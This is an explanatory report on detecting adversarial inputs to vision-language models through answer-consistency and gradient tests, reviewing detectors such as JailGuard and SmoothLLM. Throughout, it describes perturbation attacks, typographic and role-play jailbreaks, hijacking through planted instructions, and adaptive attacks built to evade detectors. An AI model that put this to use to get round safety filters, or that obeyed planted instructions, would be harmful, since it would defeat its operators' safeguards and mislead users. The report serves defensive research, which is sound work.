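# Detecting adversarial inputs to multimodal models by answer consistency and gradient size

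## What is an adversarial input to a multimodal model, and what does a detector do?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of data. This report mainly discusses vision-language models, which take images and text and return either text or a score for how well the image and text match. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and moderate online content. An adversarial input is an image, a prompt or both that someone has designed to make the model give an answer its operator does not want. That answer might be a wrong label, a caption the attacker chose, or help with something the model would normally refuse.

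Developers can retrain a model until an attack stops working, or leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a program that inspects each input and flags suspicious ones. Two families of detector are based on the idea that attacks are fragile. Slightly altering an attack should change the model's answer, so a consistency test flags inputs whose altered copies (variants) get conflicting answers. The model should also be unusually sensitive at an attack, so a gradient test computes how fast the output would change as the input changes and flags inputs where that rate looks abnormal.

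### Matching models and generative models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known matching model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase. The two vectors have the same length, so cosine similarity can compare them:

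cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It raised the similarity between each picture and its own text and lowered the similarity between that picture and the other texts in the batch. To label a new picture, a user writes one phrase per candidate label ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the label whose phrase is most similar to the picture. An attacker who wants a wrong label therefore only has to move the image vector closer to the wrong phrase than to the right one.

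Generative models produce a text answer instead of scores. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-copied example with three parts. CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of vectors Z. A projector, here a single matrix W, converts them into vectors H = W·Z of the size that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes these "visual tokens" together with the user's question and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Two good answers to the same question can be worded differently, so a consistency test on a generative model has to determine whether they mean the same thing, whereas on CLIP it can compare numbers.

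The three-part layout is still in use. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), describes a vision encoder, a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of image features into one token, and a language model with up to 235 billion parameters. Most multimodal models still start from a pretrained vision encoder, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* by Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), but some recent ones train the encoder from scratch with the rest of the model, and a few feed image patches directly into the language model. A detector that works on the encoder's vectors can't be used on this last kind of model, which has no separate encoder. In controlled comparisons, Brown and colleagues found that encoder-free models were worse at answering questions about images, which is some reason to expect that dedicated vision components will stay in use.

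### Four kinds of adversarial input

In the textbook case, the attacker changes the label or caption a model gives a photograph by adding a perturbation, a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers limit the strength of the pattern with a perturbation budget, usually written ε. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. On the 0-to-1 scale that many papers use, 8/255 is about 0.031. The budget limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so the attacker can make coordinated changes to all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

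In symbols, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. The original image is x, the correct label is y, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets more wrong. Undefended models fail at values of ε far below 8/255. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares CLIP's accuracy on clean images with its accuracy under attack at ε = 1/255, a single brightness step. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet breeds and from 85.7% to 14.7% on a dataset of general objects. The second drop was the smallest, in percentage points, among the datasets where CLIP was accurate on clean images.

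Those attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label would do. A targeted attack aims at one particular output, which can be a whole sentence if the model is generative. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports an experiment on LLaVA with six target captions, including a false claim about vaccines and advice to sell one's stocks, and 25 images for each. At a budget of 4/255, the attack forced the chosen caption every time when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder, and never when it used encoders fine-tuned to withstand perturbations. The experiment covers only one early model, but it locates the weakness in the encoder, because the language model was the same throughout.

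Perturbations can also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. In these attacks, the attacker cares little about how the model describes the picture. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) reviews a number of them, and they vary more than attacks that change captions. Some start from a photograph and keep the changes within a budget. At least one starts from random noise, so the result isn't a faint change to an original photograph. All of them depend on precise pixel values that mean nothing to a human reader.

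Some adversarial images instead contain written instructions in large, legible words, and the attack works because the model reads them. Ye and colleagues describe methods that put a forbidden request into a picture to get it past safeguards that examine only the text prompt. These attacks don't involve small pixel changes, so a perturbation budget isn't a useful measure of them.

A prompt built to get past a model's refusals can also be text alone, with no image. It is usually called a jailbreak, a term that covers any input that gets a model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent, including the two sorts of image just described. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) formulates the attacker's problem as making the output as harmful as possible while keeping the input's apparent toxicity below the level at which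 a filter would catch it. Some text jailbreaks are fluent English, such as a role-play scenario. Others end in a string of characters that an optimisation procedure found and that no person would write.

What a test can catch depends on the kind of adversarial input. Many of the variants in a consistency test come from pixel operations such as blurring or shifting the image, which disturb a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. These operations should do very little to an instruction printed across the picture in large type, because it is still readable after a mild blur. Text prompts can't be blurred, so they are reworded instead. A good result on faint perturbations is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the other kinds, and one should check which kind a paper tested before believing a claim about "adversarial inputs" in general. Real attacks also mix the kinds, and Ye and colleagues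 describe one that joins written text, a harmful picture and a perturbed image in a single composite.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, and so can compute gradients and follow them towards a successful perturbation. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Ye and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, which is common with vision-language models because many of them use public encoders. LLaVA's makers, for instance, kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout training, so anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of LLaVA's image encoder. Attackers can also craft an image using public encoders and try it on a closed product. In a 2023 experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, images made this way caused Google's Bard chatbot to give wrong descriptions 22% of the time.

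The same categories of access apply to the defender. A test that compares answers for consistency needs only the model's outputs, so anyone who can query the model can run it. A gradient test needs white-box access to the model or to a substitute model.

A static attack is made without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to fool the model and avoid being flagged. An attack can be static even when the attacker knows everything about the model. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, give their attacker full white-box access to a CLIP-style model. The attack in their main experiments is still static because it optimises only the scores for the class labels.

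### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector computes a score that should be higher for adversarial inputs, and flags an input when its score reaches a threshold. The score measures disagreement between answers in a consistency test, and is typically the size of a gradient in a gradient test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead train a small network to produce the score. They compare the image and three weakly altered copies of it with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, then condense the similarities into 43 numbers, which the network turns into one score. They pick the threshold on validation data.

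A detector can also have several stages. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) first checks whether an image gives consistent results under changes that preserve its content. This check takes almost no computation and clears most clean images. For harder cases, it compares texts, and it uses a large language model to resolve conflicting answers only when necessary.

Whichever score a detector uses, its threshold produces two kinds of mistake. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 harmless inputs and 100 adversarial ones. These counts are invented, but the error rates are roughly those that Vashagh and Razavi-Far report for their full detector against a standard static attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes.

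| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 93 of 100, or 93%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, here 93 of 143, or 65%. Precision depends on the detector and on the share of all inputs that are adversarial. With 10,000 harmless inputs instead of 1,000, recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same, but 500 false alarms would lower precision to about 16%.

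Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so a detector's false-alarm and miss rates depend on the threshold chosen. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold, is the probability that a randomly picked adversarial input scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. If two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the adversarial input scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means harmless inputs tend to score higher.

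The obvious first score to try is the model's own confidence, since an attack might lower it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this baseline with the same CLIP-style models. Against one optimisation-based attack on STL-10, another set of small photographs, confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63, while their detector reached 0.98. Confidence can fail because an attacked model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. On a third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, confidence did marginally better than their detector against the same attack, so the baseline is always worth running.

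AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that are impractical to use, so it can understate a loss in practical performance. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far reduced their detector to its simplest group of features, AUROC fell only from 0.987 to 0.947, but recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 93% to 74%. At that rate, the reduced detector missed 26 of every 100 attacks instead of 7.

All of these numbers also depend on which attacks the test included. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against static attacks. The figure was 0.82 when the attack took their detector into account, but the two experiments followed different protocols, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of changing the attack.

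## Why should an attack be less stable than an ordinary input?

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. For CLIP, the boundary between "dog" and "cat" consists of the images that match both phrases equally well. To attack a photograph of a dog, an optimiser, the program that searches for the perturbation, moves the image step by step from the dog side towards the cat side. Attackers have a reason to stop soon after the image crosses, because further steps tend to make the change more visible. That leaves the image just past the boundary, where a little random noise or a slight blur can push it back and change the label. An ordinary photograph hasn't been moved towards a boundary, so the same noise should usually leave its label unchanged.

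A short calculation shows why the size of a gradient carries some of the same information as a consistency test.

### From noise to gradients

Let g(x) be the margin at image x, meaning the score of the chosen label minus the score of its nearest rival. The margin is positive, and the label changes when it falls below zero. The input gradient ∇g records how fast the margin changes as each pixel value changes. Now add noise η, drawing a separate random amount for every pixel value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, then

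g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + ∇g · η

The last term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian amounts, so it is also Gaussian. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is σ‖∇g‖, where ‖∇g‖ is the length, or norm, of the gradient. The label flips when this term is below −g, which happens with probability

P(flip) ≈ Φ(−g / (σ‖∇g‖))

Φ(z) is the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The table gives worked examples for three invented inputs, with σ = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about two and a half brightness steps.

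| Input | Margin g | Gradient norm ‖∇g‖ | Typical change in margin, σ‖∇g‖ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that stopped early | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 20 | 0.2 | practically 0 |
| Attack pushed further | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | practically 0 |

Noise flips the early-stopping attack in almost a third of the copies, so ten noisy copies would expose it about 97% of the time. To flip, the photograph would need a change 40 times the typical size, and the pushed attack in the last row would need one 100 times the typical size, so this attack is more stable than the photograph. Stronger noise doesn't help, because at σ = 0.2 the photograph would flip about 2% of the time and the pushed attack still almost never would. So only weakly optimised attacks, which end up close to a boundary, are unstable.

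The formula also shows why the two kinds of test can give different results. A noise test depends on both the margin and the gradient, while the simplest gradient test depends only on the gradient. Noise changes the answer 16% of the time for an attack with a margin of 0.1 and a gradient norm of 10, but a test that looks for large gradients would miss this attack because its gradient is half the size of the photograph's. Judged by gradient alone, a photograph with a margin of 8 and a gradient norm of 100 looks as suspicious as the early-stopping attack, even though noise almost never changes its answer.

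### Why ordinary images survive noise

Even ordinary photographs lie close to a boundary. If the margin g changes at a constant rate, the nearest boundary is at distance g/‖∇g‖, which is 0.4 for the photograph in the table. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves a 224-by-224-pixel image about 3.9, nearly ten times as far. The photograph keeps its label because the noise spreads over 150,528 independent directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. An attacker who knows the gradient can move the image in that direction, and the change needed is only about a quarter of a brightness step per pixel value when spread evenly over the image.

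*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a general version of this. For classifiers whose boundaries are flat enough, the random noise needed to change a label is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input values. For the image above, √d is 388. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) works in the other direction for a linear model, deriving the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, although the noise has a typical length of 5.54. This follows from the formula above, since Φ(−0.23/0.1) is about 1%.

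Real networks aren't linear. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices through one network's boundary near a single image. The boundary is strongly curved in some slices, flat in others, and very far from the image in a slice along two random directions. The flip formula is therefore a guide only for small noise, and it becomes unreliable once the noise is large enough for the gradient to change.

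### Three detectors built on the idea

Researchers used this instability to detect attacks on ordinary image classifiers well before they applied it to multimodal models. In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020) named greater sensitivity to perturbation as one of the two properties that leading detectors relied on.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares a classifier's answer on an image with its answers on copies simplified by three operations, called squeezers. The first rounds each colour value to a coarser scale, for instance 32 levels instead of 256. The second replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The third averages similar patches across a wider area. Each copy's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its label probabilities and those of the original image. Scores range from 0 to 2, and a change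 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8) scores 1.4. The detector flags the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using only harmless images, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%.

In tests with up to eleven static attacks per dataset, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The false-positive rates were 4%, 5% and 8%, respectively.

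The averages combine very different detection rates. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 91% of the inputs from each of the six targeted attacks, all of which minimize the perturbation. It caught only 64% of those from an attack that repeats small steps within a fixed limit, and 43% of those from an attack that takes one large step. Xu and colleagues suspected that these two attacks make perturbations too large for squeezing to remove.

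Distance past the boundary may also explain the results for the repeated-step attack, since nothing makes that attack stop once it succeeds. The classifier's average confidence was 99.7% on its images, against 76% to 92% for the targeted attacks, as would be expected if its images lay further past the boundary. But the one-step attack doesn't fit this explanation, because its average confidence was only 64% and it was the hardest to detect. Perturbation size doesn't explain everything either, because one targeted attack changed the images more than the repeated-step attack did, yet the detector caught every example of it. Both factors probably matter, but about 50 test images per attack are too few to say much more.

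*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) tests for a subtler effect of noise than a changed label. Suppose the classifier labels an image "cat". The test adds noise many times and measures how much, on average, the score for each other label rises relative to the score for "cat". It then compares these increases with those that noise produces on clean cat pictures, and flags the image if any increase is unusually large. The test uses several types and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each, and combines the results by vote.

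Against a static attack, the test flagged 99.6% to 99.9% of adversarial images on five ImageNet classifiers, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers it flagged 94% to 99%, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. The label that gained most was also a good guess at the correct one. A classifier built on these gains raised the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

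The flip formula can't fully explain this success. In that approximation, noise is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so the average gain of any label would be zero. A consistent drift towards the true label has to come from the curvature of the margin. The next term of the expansion captures this curvature and averages to σ²/2 times the sum of the margin's second derivatives. Roth and colleagues describe the geometry as a cone, in which the adversarial image lies in a narrow region of the wrong label surrounded by the true label, and most sideways moves lead back towards the true label. Noise raised the probability of the true label faster than that of any other, but usually not enough to make it the most probable, so a test that only counted flipped labels would have missed much of what theirs detected.

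The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) is the one most directly based on the geometry. As described above, random noise rarely changes an ordinary image's label, but a gradient-guided search reaches a boundary quickly. The detector checks for both properties. It adds Gaussian noise and measures how much the label probabilities change. It then attacks the image and counts the gradient steps needed to reach another label, once aiming at a particular label and once at any label. It flags an image that is too unstable under noise or takes too many steps to attack.

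On ImageNet, with a static attack and a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255), the combined detector caught about 98% of adversarial images at a 5% false-positive rate. In the same test, feature squeezing caught 67% or 30%, depending on the attack. With a budget of 0.1, which often distorts the picture visibly, the combined detector caught 90% of adversarial images from one attack and 57% from the other.

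### Attacks that go well past the boundary

Yu and colleagues also deliberately produced the situation in the last row of the table. They gave the optimiser a second objective, to keep the classifier's answer steady under noise, and ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After about 100 steps the adversarial images were roughly as stable as clean ones, and with more steps they became even more stable, so the noise test alone was useless. But the images had also moved deep into the wrong region, and the number of steps needed to attack them again rose at about the same point. By step 400, that number was clearly higher than for most clean photographs.

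The reason for combining the two checks is that an attack that passes one tends to fail the other, but the protection was only partial. Against an attack designed to pass both, the combined detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 20%, and at least 26% at a false-positive rate of 10%.

The combination also depends on ordinary images behaving as described, which they didn't do on CIFAR-10. The classifier there tolerated noise of only σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, which the researchers said puts them comparatively further from a boundary. The researchers recommended using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

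An attack can end up well past the boundary without any special objective. Roth and colleagues followed the straight line from clean CIFAR-10 images to their adversarial versions and found that the label changed, on average, 43% of the way along, so more than half of the perturbation came after the attack had succeeded. The adversarial images were also slightly further from the nearest boundary than the clean ones, at an average distance of 0.37 against 0.27. This contradicts the idea that an attack stops just past the boundary, at least for attacks that use up a fixed budget. Their test still worked because it measured the direction of the drift. Its detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 optimisation steps, so stability depends on where the image ends up, and a long search isn't enough to achieve it if the budget is tight and the optimiser targets only the label.

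All three detectors later failed against attackers who accounted for them. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks got past feature squeezing when run at stronger settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an attack with a custom objective that exposed flaws in Roth and colleagues' test.

The most direct challenge to this premise for multimodal models comes from a study of CLIP. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise to clean and adversarial images from 16 datasets and measured how far CLIP's image vector moved, relative to its length. The attack was a standard one that sought to maximise the classification loss within a budget of 1/255. Under noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, the vectors of the adversarial images moved less than those of the clean images. They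 started to move disproportionately only under stronger noise. The researchers call this "false stability", and their defence treats an unusually small movement as the sign of an attack. At these lower noise levels, a consistency test that flagged large movements would tend to flag clean images instead of adversarial ones.

The proposed explanation is that the optimiser has already followed the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, leaving little for random noise to act on. This isn't quite a proof, because for small noise the average squared movement in the encoder's output depends only on the overall size of the encoder's derivatives at that image, regardless of how the image was produced. The measurements do suggest that those derivatives are smaller at adversarial images, which would also mislead a gradient test that looked for high sensitivity in the encoder.

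Xing and colleagues also measured effects on labels, since a vector can move without changing the label. In a test with a different attack at the same budget, CLIP's average accuracy over the 16 datasets was 3.5%. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised it only to 4.8%. Combining the model's predictions over transformed copies of each image raised it to 33%, though the result varied a good deal between runs. The choice of variant therefore matters a lot, because an attack can still work after random noise is added but fail under a transformation that changes the image in a more structured way.

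### Attacks that need no boundary nearby

The argument so far assumes that someone moved an input across a boundary by a small, precise change. But an instruction printed across a picture in large letters is an obvious feature of the image, so there is no reason for the margin to be small. The attack succeeds because the model follows text that it should treat as part of the picture, and the stability of its answer doesn't show whether it has done so.

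The same goes for a jailbreak written in fluent English. If a role-play story gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, the effect comes from the story's meaning, so a paraphrase will often work too.

The argument doesn't apply, for a different reason, to some images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. When the attacker starts from random noise and doesn't care what the picture looks like, no limit on changes to the image forces the optimiser to stop near a boundary, so it can continue until the attack is as stable as the one in the table's last row.

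Attacks that work through meaning can be unstable too. A person who tries fifty phrasings and keeps the first one that gets past a refusal has also stopped searching at the first success, and may well have a prompt that barely works. A string of odd characters found by optimisation is even more like the faint perturbation, and changing a few of its characters may break it. In these cases the instability comes from how the attacker searched, so a detector can't rely on it when the attacker has time to look for a more stable attack.

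## How does comparing answers to altered copies of an input work?

JailGuard is a consistency test for models that answer in text. In *JAILGUARD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed to detect both jailbreaks and hijacking attacks with one detector. A hijacking attack plants an instruction in the input to make the model do a different task from the one its user asked for. The journal version came out in 2025, but both target models, the text model GPT-3.5 and the early vision-language model MiniGPT-4, date from 2023. The results therefore describe older models, although the method doesn't depend on either one.

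### From eight answers to one decision

The detector makes N altered copies of the input, eight by default, and sends each one to the model. A pretrained embedding model then turns each answer into a vector V, so that answers with similar wording get vectors that point in similar directions. The detector computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers:

S_ij = cos(V_i, V_j)

These numbers form an N-by-N similarity matrix, S. Row i records how similar answer i is to every answer, including itself, so there are 1s along the diagonal. Dividing each row by its sum makes its entries add up to 1, like the probabilities in a distribution:

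Q_i(k) = S_ik / (S_i1 + … + S_iN)

The detector then compares the rows using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) · log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k))

The divergence D_ij is 0 when rows i and j are identical and grows as they become less alike. The detector flags the input if any D_ij reaches the threshold θ, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

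In an invented example with three copies instead of eight, the attack still works on the first two, so the model's answers to them are nearly the same. The attack fails on the third, and the model refuses.

| | Similarity to answer 1 | To answer 2 | To answer 3 | Row after division by its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.408, 0.388, 0.204 |
| Answer 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.388, 0.408, 0.204 |
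| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence from row 1 to row 3 is

0.408 · ln(0.408/0.250) + 0.388 · ln(0.388/0.250) + 0.204 · ln(0.204/0.500) ≈ 0.19

That is more than nine times the text threshold, so the detector flags the input. Kullback-Leibler divergence isn't symmetric. From row 3 to row 1 it is 0.22, but the detector checks both directions. The divergence between rows 1 and 2 is only 0.001. If all three answers had been close, with similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the largest divergence would have been about 0.001 and the input would have passed.

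Real attacks can produce divergences much closer to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues show three examples, with divergences of 1.12 for a text hijacking, 0.22 for a text jailbreak and 0.05 for an adversarial image. The last is only twice the image threshold.

The number of copies also affects the score. Suppose seven of eight answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and the eighth has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them. The largest divergence is then 0.027, just enough to flag the input. With three answers, the same outlier would score 0.055, because it makes up a larger part of each row. A threshold chosen for eight copies therefore isn't right for three or thirty.

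The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues tried two larger embedding models on a sample of 1,000 text items, average accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the mean squared difference between rows lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2%.

JailGuard needs a separate rule for refusals. If the alterations break a jailbreak in all eight copies, the model refuses eight times in similar words, and the divergence is close to zero. JailGuard therefore flags any input for which every answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", whatever the divergence.

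A jailbreak that works on all eight altered copies still gets through, because the answers agree and none is a refusal. Under the published rules, a hijacking attack that fails on all eight copies would also get through. The model would do the user's real task each time, so the answers would agree and the detector would pass the original input with the attacker's instruction intact. The score uses only the answers to the altered copies, so it can't reflect a different answer to the original.

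### Which alterations keep the meaning?

The test relies on the assumption that an alteration breaks attacks but preserves the meaning of harmless inputs. JailGuard has 18 alterations, eight for text and ten for images, and some fit this assumption better than others.

Four of the text alterations randomly replace characters, insert a marker among them, delete them or add punctuation. Another substitutes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and another translates the prompt into a random language and back. For replacement, insertion and deletion, each character has a 0.5% chance of triggering an edit. Because a long role-play prompt can still work after so few scattered edits, insertion and replacement also have targeted versions. These use word frequencies to pick out important sentences and raise the chance of an edit there to 2.5%.

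Synonym replacement and translation, which reword the prompt, change its meaning most often. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which synonym replacement turns a "hypothetical story" into a "supposititious fib", and another in which translation drops a negative and reverses a sentence's meaning. With synonym replacement, 27.5% of harmless prompts wrongly failed the test, compared with 20.7% with translation and 11.3% with random insertion.

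This is a little surprising, because other researchers turned to rewording to protect ordinary performance. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character-level edits reduce a model's accuracy on harmless prompts too much, and proposes alterations that preserve meaning instead. The strength of the edits probably explains much of the difference. JailGuard's random insertion affects about one character in 200, whereas other defences have changed one in ten.

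For images, the alterations are horizontal and vertical flips, rotation, cropping, masking part of the picture, conversion to grey, blurring, random colour changes, solarisation (inverting the brighter pixels) and posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels, as in feature squeezing). Several of these can change the right answer to a harmless question. A horizontal flip swaps left and right and makes a street sign hard to read. Cropping can remove the object the question is about, and a grey picture can't show what colour a car is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that flips and rotations can alter an image's meaning.

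In their experiment, though, the worst alterations were colour changes and solarisation rather than geometric changes. They let about 77% of harmless inputs pass. Turning pictures upside down let 81.7% pass, the same share as blurring, and conversion to grey did best, at 84%. These figures depend on the questions asked, and flips would probably do much worse with questions about printed text or the positions of objects, so the results don't show that flips are safe in general.

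By default, JailGuard alters each copy of an image by rotating it (with probability 0.34), blurring it (0.45) or posterising it (0.21). For text, it mixes punctuation insertion, targeted insertion and translation. JailGuard mixes alterations because an attack that survives one kind may fail under another.

### What the detector caught

Zhang and colleagues assembled 11,000 items covering 15 types of attack: seven types of text jailbreak, five of text hijacking and three of image attack. The image items include 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs, and the reported rates imply the same proportions among the 10,000 text items. Every attack had already succeeded against the target model, so a detector gets no credit for flagging attacks that would have failed anyway.

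The table compares JailGuard's default mixes with the most accurate competing method for each kind of input. SmoothLLM is an earlier defence that also uses altered copies. ECSO prompts the vision-language model itself to check whether the content is harmful. Accuracy is the share of all inputs, adversarial and harmless, that a method classifies correctly.

| Input | Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
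|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | JailGuard | 86.14% | 86.10% | 80.58% |
| Text | SmoothLLM, best version | 74.33% | 44.98% | 83.09% |
| Images | JailGuard | 82.90% | 88.25% | 74.00% |
| Images | ECSO | 70.70% | 34.00% | 82.42% |

Because 60% of the inputs are harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 60%. ECSO's 70.70% is a small gain over that, and JailGuard's 82.90% is a substantial one. The only other image method in the comparison, a prompt reminding the model to behave safely, reached 61.5%. ECSO wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless images and JailGuard about 21%, so part of JailGuard's higher recall comes from flagging inputs more readily. Without AUROC figures, we can't separate this effect from a better ability to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

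On images, mixing alterations is only slightly more accurate than using the best single alteration. Converting images to grey, the best single alteration, had an accuracy of 81.10%, and the default mix did better by 1.8 percentage points.

On images, the default mix of alterations caught 92% of the attacks that use adversarial perturbations and 92% of those that combine written words with a generated picture, but only 77% of those that put words on a blank background. Each individual alteration also had lower recall on the blank-background attacks (54% to 69%) than on perturbations. This fits the expectation that legible instructions survive small changes to pixels.

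Even so, 77% is high for attacks that should be stable. MiniGPT-4 may have read the words so poorly that a blur or a rotation changed its answer. The disagreement could also come from random sampling, since a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same image, particularly when it is close to refusing. The main results don't include a comparison with eight unaltered copies, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the alterations. If repeated sampling did nearly as well, the test would be measuring how much the model's answers to a request vary, rather than how fragile the input is.

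On text, the default mix caught more than 70% of the attacks in ten of the twelve types. One of the other two types is uninformative because only 2 of its 300 prompts worked on GPT-3.5 and were included in the dataset. Detection rates varied much more across attack types when only one kind of alteration was used. Random insertion caught 97% of one type of hijacking, which combines several injection techniques, but only 58% of jailbreaks built on long written templates. Translation caught 90% of the template jailbreaks, presumably because it rewrites the whole text instead of changing a few characters.

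One of the jailbreaks that this method missed, and that SmoothLLM also missed, reads like an ordinary question about smuggling. The model answers it as if it were harmless, and the prompt contains no odd string or elaborate story that an alteration could break.

### Measuring disagreement instead of voting

Other defences use altered copies without measuring how much the answers differ. Some attacks add a string of odd characters to a forbidden request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in such a string could bring the attack's success rate below 1% on two open models of the time. Their defence therefore changes random characters in several copies of the whole prompt, judges whether each answer is a jailbreak, takes a majority vote, and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

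The two methods can treat the same set of answers very differently:

| Answers to eight altered copies | Majority vote | Disagreement test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 harmful | returns a harmful answer | passes the input |
| 7 harmful, 1 refusal | returns a harmful answer | flags the input |
| 1 harmful, 7 refusals | returns a refusal | flags the input |
| 8 refusals | returns a refusal | flags the input under the refusal rule |
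| 8 harmless but very different | returns a harmless answer | flags the input, a false alarm |

For the vote to work, the alterations have to break the attack at least half the time. Suppose each copy independently breaks it with probability α. Robey and colleagues give the chance that the defence succeeds as

P(success) = Σ_{t ≥ N/2} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t)

This is the probability that at least half of the N copies are harmless, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With eight copies, the vote stops the attack 99% of the time if α = 0.8, but only about 1% of the time if α = 1/8. Even at α = 1/8, the chance that at least one of the eight copies breaks the attack is 1 − (7/8)^8, or 66%, and one very different answer is enough for JailGuard to detect the attack. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which SmoothLLM's edits stopped a role-play jailbreak in only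 one of eight copies, and the vote let it through.

They also swapped parts between the two methods to find out where JailGuard's advantage comes from. With JailGuard's altered copies and SmoothLLM's vote, text recall fell from 86% to 42%, while precision rose from 81% to 85%. With SmoothLLM's three types of edit and JailGuard's divergence score, recall was between 83% and 87%, about twice what SmoothLLM achieved with its own vote. Precision, however, fell from above 80% to between 61% and 71%. For one type of edit, accuracy fell slightly because the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra detections.

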